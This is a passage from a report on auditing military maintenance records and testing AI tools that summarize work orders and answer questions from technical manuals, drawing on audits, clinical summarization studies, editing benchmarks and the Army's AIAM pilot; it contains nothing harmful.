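Some errors arise above the workshop, in commanders' readiness figures. DoD OIG's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) concluded that commanders of five of six squadrons flying the MV-22, a tiltrotor aircraft, had computed their readiness rates from erroneous reports and work orders. Breaking Defense (2013) reports that, in records from 2009 to 2011, maintenance staff had prepared 112 of 907 work orders inadequately and had wrongly recorded aircraft status in 167 of 200 entries for periods when an aircraft was out of reporting. Marine Corps Times (2018) reports that auditors later reviewed ten other Marine squadrons and found that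 five commanders had overstated their number of mission-capable aircraft. It traces the misreporting mainly to an unclear order.

Equipment can also lack an entry of its own. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army's Management of Force Provider Modules* (2025), covered by Army Times (2025), examined stored kits for supporting troops and found that contractors had not separately accounted for items such as skid steers, small loaders that need regular maintenance. A model asked for overdue services could easily leave such a machine out. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) identified inaccuracies in supply data, specifically in what the Army told the Defense Logistics Agency it would need.

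These audits covered particular ships, squadrons and programs, and some are old. They do not give an error rate for any service, so each unit has to measure its own.

### Three accounts of the same repair

A record can be accurate and still be the wrong one to test a tool with. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters, using 5,792 repairs of one family of cockpit displays made by GE Aerospace. Each repair had three written records: the customer's fault report, the technician's report after diagnosis, and the description of the repair. The researchers trained software to predict from one record whether the shop had replaced the processor, the key panel, both or neither. They took the correct answers from the parts transactions, which do not depend on what anyone wrote in the three records.

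They scored the predictions by macro-F1. For each possible answer, this measure combines two quantities:

precision = correct predictions of that answer / all predictions of that answer

recall = correct predictions of that answer / all repairs where that answer was true

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The processor alone was the right answer in 43 percent of repairs. Software that gave this answer every time would be right 43 percent of the time, and its F1 for that answer would be 0.60 (precision 0.43, recall 1). Its F1 for the other three would be zero, so its macro-F1 would be 0.60/4, or 0.15.

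The researchers trained a separate model for each record and tested all of them on the same 1,159 repairs, none of which were used in training. They made up the examples in the table, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

| Record | When someone writes it | Example | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's report | Before the unit reaches the shop | "Display blanks intermittently in flight" | 0.327 |
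| Technician's report | After diagnosis | "Fault isolated to processor assembly; key panel checked serviceable" | 0.783 |
| Repair action | During or after the repair | "Replaced processor assembly" | 0.910 |

The gap between scores on the customer's report and the technician's is 0.456, while the largest gain from changing the model was 0.092, measured on the repair-action text. On the customer's report, a simple method that weighs individual words scored 0.386, slightly better than the neural network. For the rarest answer, the key panel alone, a word-weighing method had an F1 of 0.07 on the customer's report and 0.62 on the technician's.

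Part of the gap exists because the technician knew more. The technician also wrote about twice as much and used a different vocabulary, and the study cannot separate these causes. It also doesn't show that a better intake form would recover the 0.456, because it didn't test one.

The researchers repeated the comparison on two public collections and found smaller gaps. For US vehicle recalls, the manufacturer's summary of the defect scored 0.148 higher than its description of the remedy. For aviation safety reports, an analyst's synopsis scored only 0.015 higher than the original narrative. When a second person had also reported the same event, models trained on first accounts scored 0.165 to 0.187 lower on the second, but this loss nearly disappeared where the two accounts were about the same length. Very short entries seem to be the main problem there.

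The study tested only classifiers trained for the task, not general language models, and only one product, whose records came from about a dozen technicians. GE Aerospace funded it and employs two of the researchers. A current language model that could also read the unit's service history might do far better than 0.33 on the customer's report, but it would still be predicting the result of a diagnosis that nobody had made yet. A score of 0.91 on the repair action measures how well the software can read an answer already in the record, so it will mislead a maintenance planner who relies on it to order parts early.

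### Which records a test may use

Ihshaish and colleagues turn this into a rule. Suppose someone takes a decision at time τ. The records that a test of that decision may use are

A(τ) = { v : τ_v ≤ τ and v ∈ P }

Here v is a record, τ_v is the time it was created, and P is the set of records the tool has permission to read. Records that satisfy the rule are called decision-time records. The rule covers records the tool retrieves itself as well as those a tester gives it. It restricts only the input, so testers can and should use later records, such as parts transactions, to work out the right answer.

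Crews often write faults on paper before anyone enters them in the database, so tests on Army work orders should apply the rule by time of entry. If a crew finds a leak on Monday and a clerk enters it on Friday, the tool could not have had that record on Wednesday, whatever date the form carries. Work orders also change as the job proceeds. An export made today contains the final status and every later note, so testers need the version that existed at the time of the decision, from the database's change log or a saved copy. Malyi and colleagues merged all the notes on a job into one text, which suits a study of past failures but would show the model later findings in a test of early diagnosis.

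The records a model may read depend on the decision it supports. A tool that suggests which part to order when a crew reports a fault may read the crew's entry, the vehicle's earlier history and the manual. A tool that helps the mechanic write the closing entry may also read the diagnosis. For each use, the unit should list the permitted records, note who writes each one and when it reaches the database, and give testers the same list.

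### A worked audit

In 2026 Brigadier General William Ottati, who manages the Air Force's transport and tanker programs, said that vendors of AI tools have to explain their "sources of truth" (DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*). When a tool reads a unit's own work orders, the unit has to give that explanation itself.

A fictional battalion has 200 vehicles and 4,000 work orders from the past year. It wants a daily summary of open faults to help supervisors decide which vehicles may leave the motor pool, which is a class 4 use. The auditors start by running Conte and colleagues' quick checks on the whole database. They count closing dates by weekday, look for any code that appears suspiciously often, and list jobs that ended before they began.

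Then they draw 400 work orders at random, enough to estimate a percentage for all the orders to within about five points. They check each order against its own text and the stockroom's record of parts issued. They also need to inspect 40 vehicles, picked separately at random, because a sample of work orders cannot reveal a fault that nobody entered.

| Problem | Checked | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
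| No fault code | 400 orders | 36 | 9% |
| Fault code contradicts the description | 364 orders with a code | 51 | 14% |
| Order reports a new part, but the stockroom issued none | 250 orders reporting a new part | 20 | 8% |
| Second order for the same job on the same vehicle | 400 orders | 16 | 4% |
| Clerk entered the fault over a week after the crew found it | 400 orders | 88 | 22% |
| Fault on the vehicle, but no open entry | 60 faults on 40 vehicles | 15 | 25% |
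| Open entry, but the vehicle no longer has the fault | 54 open entries | 9 | 17% |

The auditors count two orders as duplicates only if the vehicle and the job are the same. Identical wording isn't enough, since forty trucks may have had the same oil change. In the GE study, a third of the repair-action entries shared their text with another entry. Similar wording matters more when a developer has trained a tool on old records, because a test on near-copies of those records measures what the tool has memorized. In the recall data, 39.5 percent of the test cases had a near-duplicate in the training set.

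Missing stockroom entries also need checking. Mechanics explain that in 12 of the 20 cases they took the part from another vehicle. Nobody can show that the other eight repairs took place, and the auditors inspect those trucks the same day. Parts data also contain errors. In an older GAO audit covered by Fox News (2015), auditors could not match about 42 percent of the Army's unclassified items shipped for repair, worth $481.7 million, to shipping records.

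The most important result is the 15 unrecorded faults, because even a flawless summary of the database would miss about a quarter of the faults an inspector can see. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 36 percent. If 11 of the 15 belong to one company that has just come back from a field exercise with a stack of paper forms, the remedy is faster data entry rather than a better model.

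Until the battalion fixes this, supervisors should not release a vehicle just because the summary shows no faults. Once a clerk has removed the duplicate orders, they could still use the tool to list parts on order, which is a class 1 use. Lukens and colleagues similarly say that maintenance data in general should aim to be "sufficiently good" for a stated purpose.

The battalion should also regularly check a fresh sample of records. DoD OIG's *Summary Report* (2025), which draws lessons from nine earlier reports on stored equipment, recommends taking complete inventories, comparing transfer documents with them, and investigating any shortage.

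### When the records conflict

Ihshaish and colleagues had GE engineers and an academic review 168 wrong predictions made from technicians' reports, and the reviewers judged only 35 to be the model's fault. In 126 cases, the prediction matched the technician's report but the parts transaction did not. In 61 of those, the technician had reported a faulty part and the stockroom had issued none. The reviewers could see the model's answer and did not look at any correct predictions, so the figures do not show how common such conflicts are. Still, the review shows that a tester who treats one record as the truth may blame the model when the technician's report and the parts record conflict.

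The unit has to write a rule for these cases before it tests a tool that reads several records. For the open-fault summary, a fault should stay open until a signed repair entry with a later date closes it. A record of a part leaving the stockroom should not close it. The fictional truck in the error-code example had received its new brake chamber but still had the old one fitted, so a tool that relied on parts transactions would have reported the brakes as repaired. Where two entries give different mileages or part numbers, the tool should show both, with their dates and work order numbers, and leave the choice to a person. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system that would help, in which users can trace an assistant's answer to particular work orders and see whether a person has verified them.

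Keeping disputed faults open would leave some sound trucks parked. In the worked audit, nine of the 54 open entries were for faults that the vehicles no longer had. A mechanic needs to look at each disputed vehicle within a day or so, or supervisors will learn to ignore the list.

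## Testing summaries of maintenance records

A battalion that has cleaned up its records can test whether a model summarizes them correctly. An old truck may have several hundred work orders, most of them for oil, bulbs and tires, and a supervisor needs the few that affect whether it can leave the motor pool. A model that handles each work order well on its own can still fail to summarize such a long history.

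### How summaries of long histories fail

A summary may omit a rare safety entry. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on a tool that summarizes patients' charts. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although a note in the tool's input listed it. In other cases the input was cut short because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text, each a word or part of one), and one physician complained that a summary covered just two notes. The tool ran a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models accept far more text. But a developer may still cap the number of work orders that the search passes to the model, so testers should confirm that the model receives the whole history.

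A summary can also report a deferred fault as fixed. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined summaries of 31 calls about moving heart attack patients between hospitals. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Maintenance records often describe work that is planned but not yet done, in phrases such as "part ordered" and "replace at next service".

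A summary may merge two faults into one. For example, if a truck leaks oil from a hub and from the transfer case, it may list a single leak, so that one repair seems to have fixed both. A summary may also pair a complaint with the wrong repair, which is hard to spot because each is plausible on its own. *LogSyn* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee, 2025), a study of light aircraft records, includes a table of sample outputs in which the same complaint, an engine that choked and briefly lost power on departure, appears beside two unrelated repairs, one involving a fouled spark plug and the other a drilled crack. This may be an error in preparing the table, but a mechanic who had only the table could not tell which repair belonged to the complaint.

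A summary can hide a repeat fault even if every statement in it is true. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on civil aviation maintenance, includes a case in which a crew reported on 5 April that the weather radar showed storms in a clear sky. Mechanics replaced the control panel and transceiver, but the next crew had the same problem. At the next stop, mechanics found burn marks where the antenna meets its drive unit and replaced both. On 9 April a crew again reported that the radar was working poorly. A summary could correctly list four new parts and one new complaint without making clear that the repairs had not worked. Getting the order wrong would be worse, because a complaint dated before the last repair looks solved. Two of the 31 transfer call summaries put events in the wrong order.

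Lastly, a summary can get a detail wrong, such as a number, a side or a "not". Kahl and colleagues describe a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve moderate when the cardiology note called it "severe". *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of stroke treatment and found that naming the wrong side of the body accounted for about 45 percent of the models' fabrications. One output described a successful treatment as unsuccessful. In a summary of a truck's records, similar errors would send a mechanic to the right front brake when the left one is faulty, or report a failed brake test as a pass.

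### What the maintenance studies measured

Published tests on maintenance text mostly measure how well a model sorts records into categories. Agarwal and colleagues used 6,169 records from 2012 to 2017, mainly of Cessna 172s, each describing a problem and the action taken. GPT-4 or Gemini briefly summarized the problem and action in each record, named the failed part and assigned one of eight categories. A second model gave the summaries an average of 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy. The researchers reviewed a sample themselves but published no count of errors or omissions. Each summary covered only one record, so the study could not show whether a model would miss a repeat fault.

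Overall accuracy can mislead when some categories are rare. The method agreed with the reference labels, which Gemini had drafted and the researchers had corrected, for 90 percent of records, but its recall averaged over the eight categories was only 0.78. Leaking seals and gaskets made up 3,454 of the records, while only 50 concerned the fuel system and 76 the ignition. A model that got every fuel and ignition fault wrong would lose about two percentage points of accuracy, yet those faults can stop an engine in flight. A random sample of 300 records would contain two or three fuel faults on average, with roughly one chance in twelve of containing none.

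In *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models on just over 400 wind turbine logs. The models chose one of 26 issue categories and one of 16 types of maintenance for each log, and the researchers scored them by F1 against GPT-5's answers rather than an expert's. OpenAI's o3 came closest to GPT-5, scoring 0.89 on the issue and 0.77 on the type of maintenance, such as repair, replacement or inspection. Every model did worse on the type of maintenance, which a supervisor needs to know to tell whether a fault is still open.

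People also disagree about how to label maintenance records. Malyi and colleagues cite a study in which two expert organizations labeled the same turbine records, and the failure rates they derived for some subsystems differed by more than 300 percent. A unit should therefore write down what counts as closed before it tests anything. It also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to find the summaries that need checking. Confidence was a useful signal for o3, whose high-confidence labels scored 0.91 and low-confidence labels 0.50, but high-confidence labels from Phi-4, a small open model, scored only 0.64. The models also wrote a short description of each issue, which the researchers did not score.

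Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge of maintenance instead. The best model correctly answered 68.87 percent of 6,974 multiple-choice questions about 12 aircraft types. Another test used 50 fault trees built from real troubleshooting on Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Models had to propose the likely causes of a fault one level at a time, and the best score was 58 out of 100. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. These results matter for summaries because a model told only to include "important" faults has to work out which ones are dangerous. Instructions that name the dangerous faults are safer.

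### What doctors found in clinical notes

None of these studies counted what the summaries left out. Medicine has better data on omissions, and a medical consultation is like a maintenance history in that both contain a few vital facts among many routine ones.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 general practice consultations under 18 different set-ups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note sentence by sentence for anything the transcript did not support, then checked the transcript for relevant facts missing from the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment, which is close to this report's definition of a serious error.

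| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that omissions were only a little over twice as common as unsupported statements. There were nine times as many omissions per note. Asgari and colleagues stress that an unsupported statement was more likely to be major, at 44 percent against 17 percent for an omission, but omissions still made up 286 of the 370 major errors. Of the unsupported statements, 56 were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. The joint error code would class these as alterations.

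The instructions had a large effect on the number of errors. Telling the model to include important negations, preserve quantities and write "unknown" where the transcript lacked information cut major omissions from 24 to 10 over the 25 notes, and major unsupported statements from four to one. Having the model first extract a list of facts and then write the note from it raised major omissions from 24 to 47 and major unsupported statements from four to 25. In another series, revised instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero.

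That zero may not hold for new conversations, because the researchers revised the instructions while testing them on the same 25 consultations. Most of the researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company, according to the preprint by Asgari and colleagues, and the first prompts came from its product. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1, in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*. Each model wrote a senior doctor's ward round record for 256 poisoning patients, and three emergency physicians compared these with the hospital's own records without knowing which were which. The models' records contained about as many fabrications as the doctors' records, but more than twice as many omissions.

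| Average per record | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Quality score (out of 25) | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |

DeepSeek's records had the most omissions but also the highest score for quality. A unit that asks supervisors to rate summaries out of five could likewise choose the tool that leaves out the most. The study also found potential for permanent harm in eight of DeepSeek's records, five of GPT-5.1's and two of the doctors'. It reports this difference as statistically significant, but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference may be due to chance.

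Other studies have also found that summaries often omit information. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, physicians' comments on 147 chart summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times, though the comments cover only what the physicians noticed. Kahl and colleagues also cite Williams and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which found that 47 of 100 summaries omitted relevant information, although the average error had a low potential for harm. Fabrication rates vary much more between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) reports a range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent in medical summaries, and adds that only one of 30 studies in a recent review had analyzed the risk to patients. A buyer should not expect any of these rates to hold for truck records.

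The length of the output also matters. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026), a larger model that wrote longer notes left out less but made slightly more errors in what it added. Limiting a truck summary to five sentences for readability can therefore affect safety, and testers should use the same limit as the finished tool.

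### Errors that build up over repeated edits

A clerk might have a model update the previous day's summary each morning instead of writing a new one from the work orders. Each update then starts from text that a model wrote, so errors can carry over from day to day and accumulate.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how accurately models edit documents, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music. The edits come in pairs that undo each other, so a perfect model would reproduce the original and nobody had to write correct answers. For example, a model splits an organization's accounts into one file per expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program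 extracts the facts from the final document and compares them with those in the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. Each set also includes related documents that the task does not need, as a real search might return.

The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows the percentage of content that survived for the best three, and for one of those three when it could use tools to read and write files and run code.

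| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 89.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

The top three models lost an average of 25 percent of document content, and all 19 lost about half on average. All four GPT models that had tools did worse with them, by an average of six points. This may be partly because using tools gave the models two to five times as much text to process. Models also lost more of longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 percent of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent in those of 10,000. Removing documents the task didn't need raised GPT-5.4's main score from 71.5 to 77.8.

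Laban and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered a document's score by ten points or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38 percent of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55 percent. A summary that a model updates daily could therefore be right for two weeks and omit several faults the next day, so a few clean spot checks are weak evidence that it will stay accurate. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a supervisor would not notice by counting the faults in a summary.

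Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, with little human checking between steps and a simple set of tools, and says that checks built into commercial products can reduce the damage. Losses also vary by type of document, and the stronger models lost less than 1 percent of Python code on average. Newer models have since replaced all three of the best performers. Scores had already risen from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. The figure of 25 percent is therefore out of date as an estimate for a current tool. The benchmark is public, so a buyer can run it on the model being offered.

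The figure also does not apply to a summary that a model writes in one step. Writing each daily summary from the work orders, and never from the previous summary, is a simple precaution that works however good the model is.

### Writing the test

The test starts with a list of required facts for each history. Two mechanics write it separately, from the records that existed on the chosen date, and settle their differences before anyone runs the tool. For the fictional battalion's summary of open faults, the list for each fault might include:

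- the vehicle, the faulty part and its position, such as "left rear"
- the status, in the unit's own terms for open, deferred and closed
- any restriction, such as "do not drive"
- any reading or part number that a mechanic would act on, with its unit
- the date of any earlier repair for the same fault

Testers then keep three scores:

omission rate = required facts missing / required facts

alteration rate = required facts present but wrong / required facts present

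fabrication rate = unsupported statements / statements in the summary

If a history has 12 required facts and the summary contains 10 of them, one with the wrong status, the omission rate is 2/12, or 17 percent, and the alteration rate is 1/10, or 10 percent. A single score of nine correct out of 12 would combine two kinds of error that have different remedies. Omissions may call for changes to the instructions or the search, while a wrong status might call for a program that copies the status directly from the database. Testers should mark serious errors separately within each score.

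Testers also need to over-sample rare, serious faults. If 60 of the battalion's 4,000 work orders a year concern faults that could kill someone, a random sample of 300 would contain four or five. The battalion can collect more from the rest of its brigade, or plant real entries about such faults in the histories of other vehicles of the same model. Planted entries should appear at different depths in the histories, because a tool may handle recent work orders better than old ones.

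Over-sampling serious faults makes the pooled omission rate misleading. Suppose the tool omits three of 300 serious faults and eight of 100 routine ones. The pooled rate is 11 of 400, or 2.8 percent. But routine faults make up 98.5 percent of work orders, so the rate in daily use would be 0.985 × 8 + 0.015 × 1, or about 7.9 percent. The figure that matters for safety is the 1 percent rate for serious faults.

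A model may also give different summaries of the same history, because it chooses among likely words partly at random. If it omits a certain fault one time in five, the chance of seeing the omission at least once is 20 percent with one run, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. Zhu and colleagues ran each case once, so they could not measure this variation. The battalion should run each case at least five times and count it as a failure if any run fails, since a supervisor will see only one summary.

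### How many cases a test needs

A perfect result on a small test proves little. If a tool has a true miss rate of p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1 percent, this gives 298.07, so the tool has to pass 299 cases without a miss. Dividing 3 by the rate gives roughly the same number. A larger test can allow one miss.

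| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Asgari and colleagues reported no major omissions in 25 notes. By the same arithmetic, that result would be consistent with a major omission in as many as 11 percent of notes, even if the researchers had used fresh consultations.

The tester has to choose the number of cases and the number of permitted misses in advance. Adding cases after a failure until the result looks good will let a bad tool pass. A strict test can also reject good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing 299 cases without a miss. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. Planning for 473 cases and one permitted miss raises it to 92 percent, which is usually worth the extra effort.

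The cases also have to be independent. Running 60 histories five times gives 60 cases rather than 300. Faults from the same vehicle tend to share an author, a format and a set of abbreviations, so a tool that misses one is more likely to miss the next. Statisticians estimate the loss with

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of cases from each vehicle and r measures how alike those cases are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 faults from 30 trucks and an r of 0.2, the test is worth about 107 independent cases. No misses in 107 would only rule out rates above 2.8 percent. The simplest solution is to take each case from a different vehicle.

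The battalion has only 200 vehicles, so it borrows maintenance histories from its brigade and uses each vehicle at most once for each type of failure. The results below are fictional, and the last column gives the highest true rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence.

| Situation in the history | Cases | Failures | True rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One serious safety fault among routine work | 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
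| Fault deferred, or part received but not fitted | 299 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Two similar faults on one vehicle | 150 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Fault that came back after a repair | 150 | 9 | 10.2% |
| Reading, part number or "not" that a mechanic would act on | 299 | 1 | 1.6% |

The tester can check these 1,197 cases fairly quickly because they already know which fact to look for. To find fabrications, someone has to compare whole summaries with their sources, which the battalion does for a random sample of 100.

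If the battalion has set a 1 percent limit for every type of serious error, the tool has passed only one of the five tests. The developer could have a program copy each fault's status from the database, which should stop most deferred faults from appearing as fixed. The battalion would then have to test the new version on fresh histories. Reusing the old ones would repeat the weakness of the clinical study, in which the researchers adjusted the instructions using the same cases they scored.

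### What automatic detectors can catch

Several companies sell software that checks a model's output for fabrications. Adams and Banerjee (2026), in *HemingwAI*, describe one such product from ASRC Federal, the contractor they work for. It splits an answer into claims, searches a set of reference documents for passages about each one, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The confidence score is the percentage of claims that are supported. In one example, 18 of 22 claims were supported, so the answer scored 81.8 percent. During a demonstration on Army doctrine, a model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". The software flagged the error and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

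Adams and Banerjee also ran the software on random batches of 100 from a public set of about 15,000 questions and answers, some of which contain fabrications. It detected fabrications 11 to 21 percent better than Llama 3.2, a small open model, used alone. That is a weak baseline, and batches of 100 leave a wide margin of error. The pilot used doctrine manuals rather than maintenance records, so a unit would need to repeat the measurement on its own work orders.

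A larger problem is that this kind of check can examine only the claims in the output. A summary of the private's inspection sheet could leave out the cracked engine housing and still score 100 percent. So could a summary of the radar's records that correctly listed each new part but left out that the radar kept failing. The software has a separate small model that rates an answer's completeness, but Adams and Banerjee do not report how often it detects a missing fact. A detector would also mark a false statement as supported if the model had copied it from a false work order.

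A unit can also start from the records and look for each open fault in the summary. If a language model does the matching, it needs testing too. The unit can, for example, delete one serious fault from each of 299 correct summaries and count how many of the deletions the model finds. If the summarizing tool has to give a work order number with every fault it lists, ordinary programs can do some of the matching more reliably.

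| Failure | Detector that checks each claim | Program that compares with the database |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fault left out | Misses it | Finds any open work order missing from the summary |
| Deferred fault reported as fixed | Should find it if the search returns the latest entry | Finds it from the status field |
| Two faults merged | May miss it, since each half has support | Finds it if one of the two numbers is missing |
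| Repeat fault missed | Misses it | Finds two orders with the same fault code on one vehicle |
| Number changed | Should find it | Finds it by comparing the number with the same work order |
| "Not" added or lost | Should find it | Usually misses it |

The program's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the fields it compares. In the fictional audit, more than a fifth of work orders had a missing or wrong fault code, and a search for repeat faults by code would miss many of them.

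## Testing answers drawn from technical manuals

A mechanic who knows what is wrong with a truck still has to look up the approved repair in the technical manual. Ha and colleagues cite estimates that this kind of search takes up between 20 and 40 percent of an aircraft technician's working day. One job on a connector in an Airbus A320's anti-skid system drew on 62 manual sections and 11 other documents with a combined weight of about 6.25 pounds. Keyword search often fails because manufacturers use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer". A tool that finds the right page in seconds would save time and might also lead some technicians who skip the manual under schedule pressure to use it.

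### The Army's AI-Assisted Maintenance tool

The US Army's Communications-Electronics Command (CECOM) began work on such a tool, AI-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), around late 2024 to help the civilian logistics representatives who advise units on difficult repairs. At first the developers gave a model a manual and let it answer questions. Colonel Cory Armstead of CECOM recalls in DefenseScoop's *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (2026) that this produced "a lot of hallucinations". After several attempts, the developers had the model navigate digitized manuals and pull text directly from them.

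By October 2026, CECOM had digitized 200 to 250 manuals, and about 4,000 users had given feedback, mostly to ask for more equipment or changes to the procedures. The goal is about 7,500 manuals, according to 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, so the tool covers roughly 3 percent of the planned collection. According to the same summary, the Army will keep training maintainers to use paper manuals as a backup, as current rules require.

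A soldier identifies the equipment by its stock number and describes the fault, sometimes as briefly as "screen broke". The tool has separate workflows for general questions, operation, maintenance, troubleshooting and routine checks. The routine-check workflow lists the inspections due at each interval and drafts an editable DA Form 5988-E, the Army's inspection worksheet, for a supervisor to review. If the tool cannot resolve a fault, it passes the ticket and its history to a logistics representative, who tries to help remotely before anyone travels to the unit. The developers are also working on a feature called Battleshort, which will let a soldier in combat skip the tool and go straight to the representative.

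In the July Army article *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers*, Chmielewski (2026) credits human oversight with keeping the tool "100 percent accurate". The published evidence does not support that figure. The most detailed account of a test is *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing* (Chmielewski and Murphy, 2025). One battalion used the tool for six days on three systems, and the developers added 22 features between test days. Soldiers liked it, and fixing problems that quickly is good development practice, but the battalion never tested the same version throughout. Other Army articles give user numbers, such as the 2,000 regular users that Chmielewski (2026) reported in June in *CECOM ILSC brings its AI innovation to Soldiers and stakeholders*. None of these articles gives an error rate, a set of test questions or a count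 of missing warnings.

The July article also undercuts its own claim. It describes a dashboard that ranks the problems users report, notably errors and omissions in the manuals, some of which are decades old. The tool's answers would repeat those errors and omissions. The claim may mean only that staff check each digitized manual against the original, a sensible precaution that would cover only the first step in producing an answer.

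### How retrieval works and where it fails

Developers first convert the manuals into text or page images and divide them into passages. Software then represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a mechanic asks a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and selects the closest passages, often five. A model reads those passages and writes an answer.

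Converting manuals to text can introduce errors that reach every user. Jo (2026), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul), used a model to extract the text of 40 Airbus and Boeing manuals. The model got 1.85 percent of characters wrong on average. Many of these errors are probably harmless, but a wrong digit in a table of torque values can be dangerous.

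Dividing a manual into pages can separate a warning from the job it belongs to. Ha and colleagues asked their Cessna 172 tool which caution applies to installing an avionics unit. The procedure starts on page 333, two figures follow, and the caution is on page 336. The search missed it because it treated each page as a separate document. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, had the same problem with an engine manual when the instructions for removing a cylinder ran on to another page. Their system takes its tool lists from a fixed table, and it listed the right tools for the cylinder even though the instructions it gave were incomplete.

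The search can also return the wrong page. Aircraft manuals contain tasks with nearly identical titles, such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal". When Ha and colleagues asked how to remove a radio antenna, the search returned five wrong pages. One showed a diagram of the antenna, and the model made up a procedure from it. The answer left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch, and began with disconnecting the cable, which is the manual's last step.

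*Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing for US defense staff, describes retrieval as restricting a model to the text of the uploaded documents. The antenna answer shows that this restriction can be loose. The briefing's practical advice is better. It recommends checking the tool's citations and searching the original document by hand for context that the answer left out.

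When an answer comes from the right page of the wrong vehicle's manual, the error is hard to notice. Sorting manuals by date will not solve this, because the newest manual may describe an older model. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from software, where the documentation for version 3.6.15 of the Python programming language is more recent than that for version 3.8.10. In tests on software manuals and amended British laws, *VersionRAG* found that organizing documents by version and searching only the relevant version raised scores by 21 to 47 points. A maintenance tool can do the same with the model and serial number on a vehicle's data plate, if someone has recorded which vehicles each manual covers and which edition is current.

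The model can misread a table even when it has the right page. A torque value in the Cessna manual depends on both the diameter of the tube and the material of the fitting, so reading the neighboring column would produce a wrong answer that still appears on the correct page.

### What the Cessna study measured

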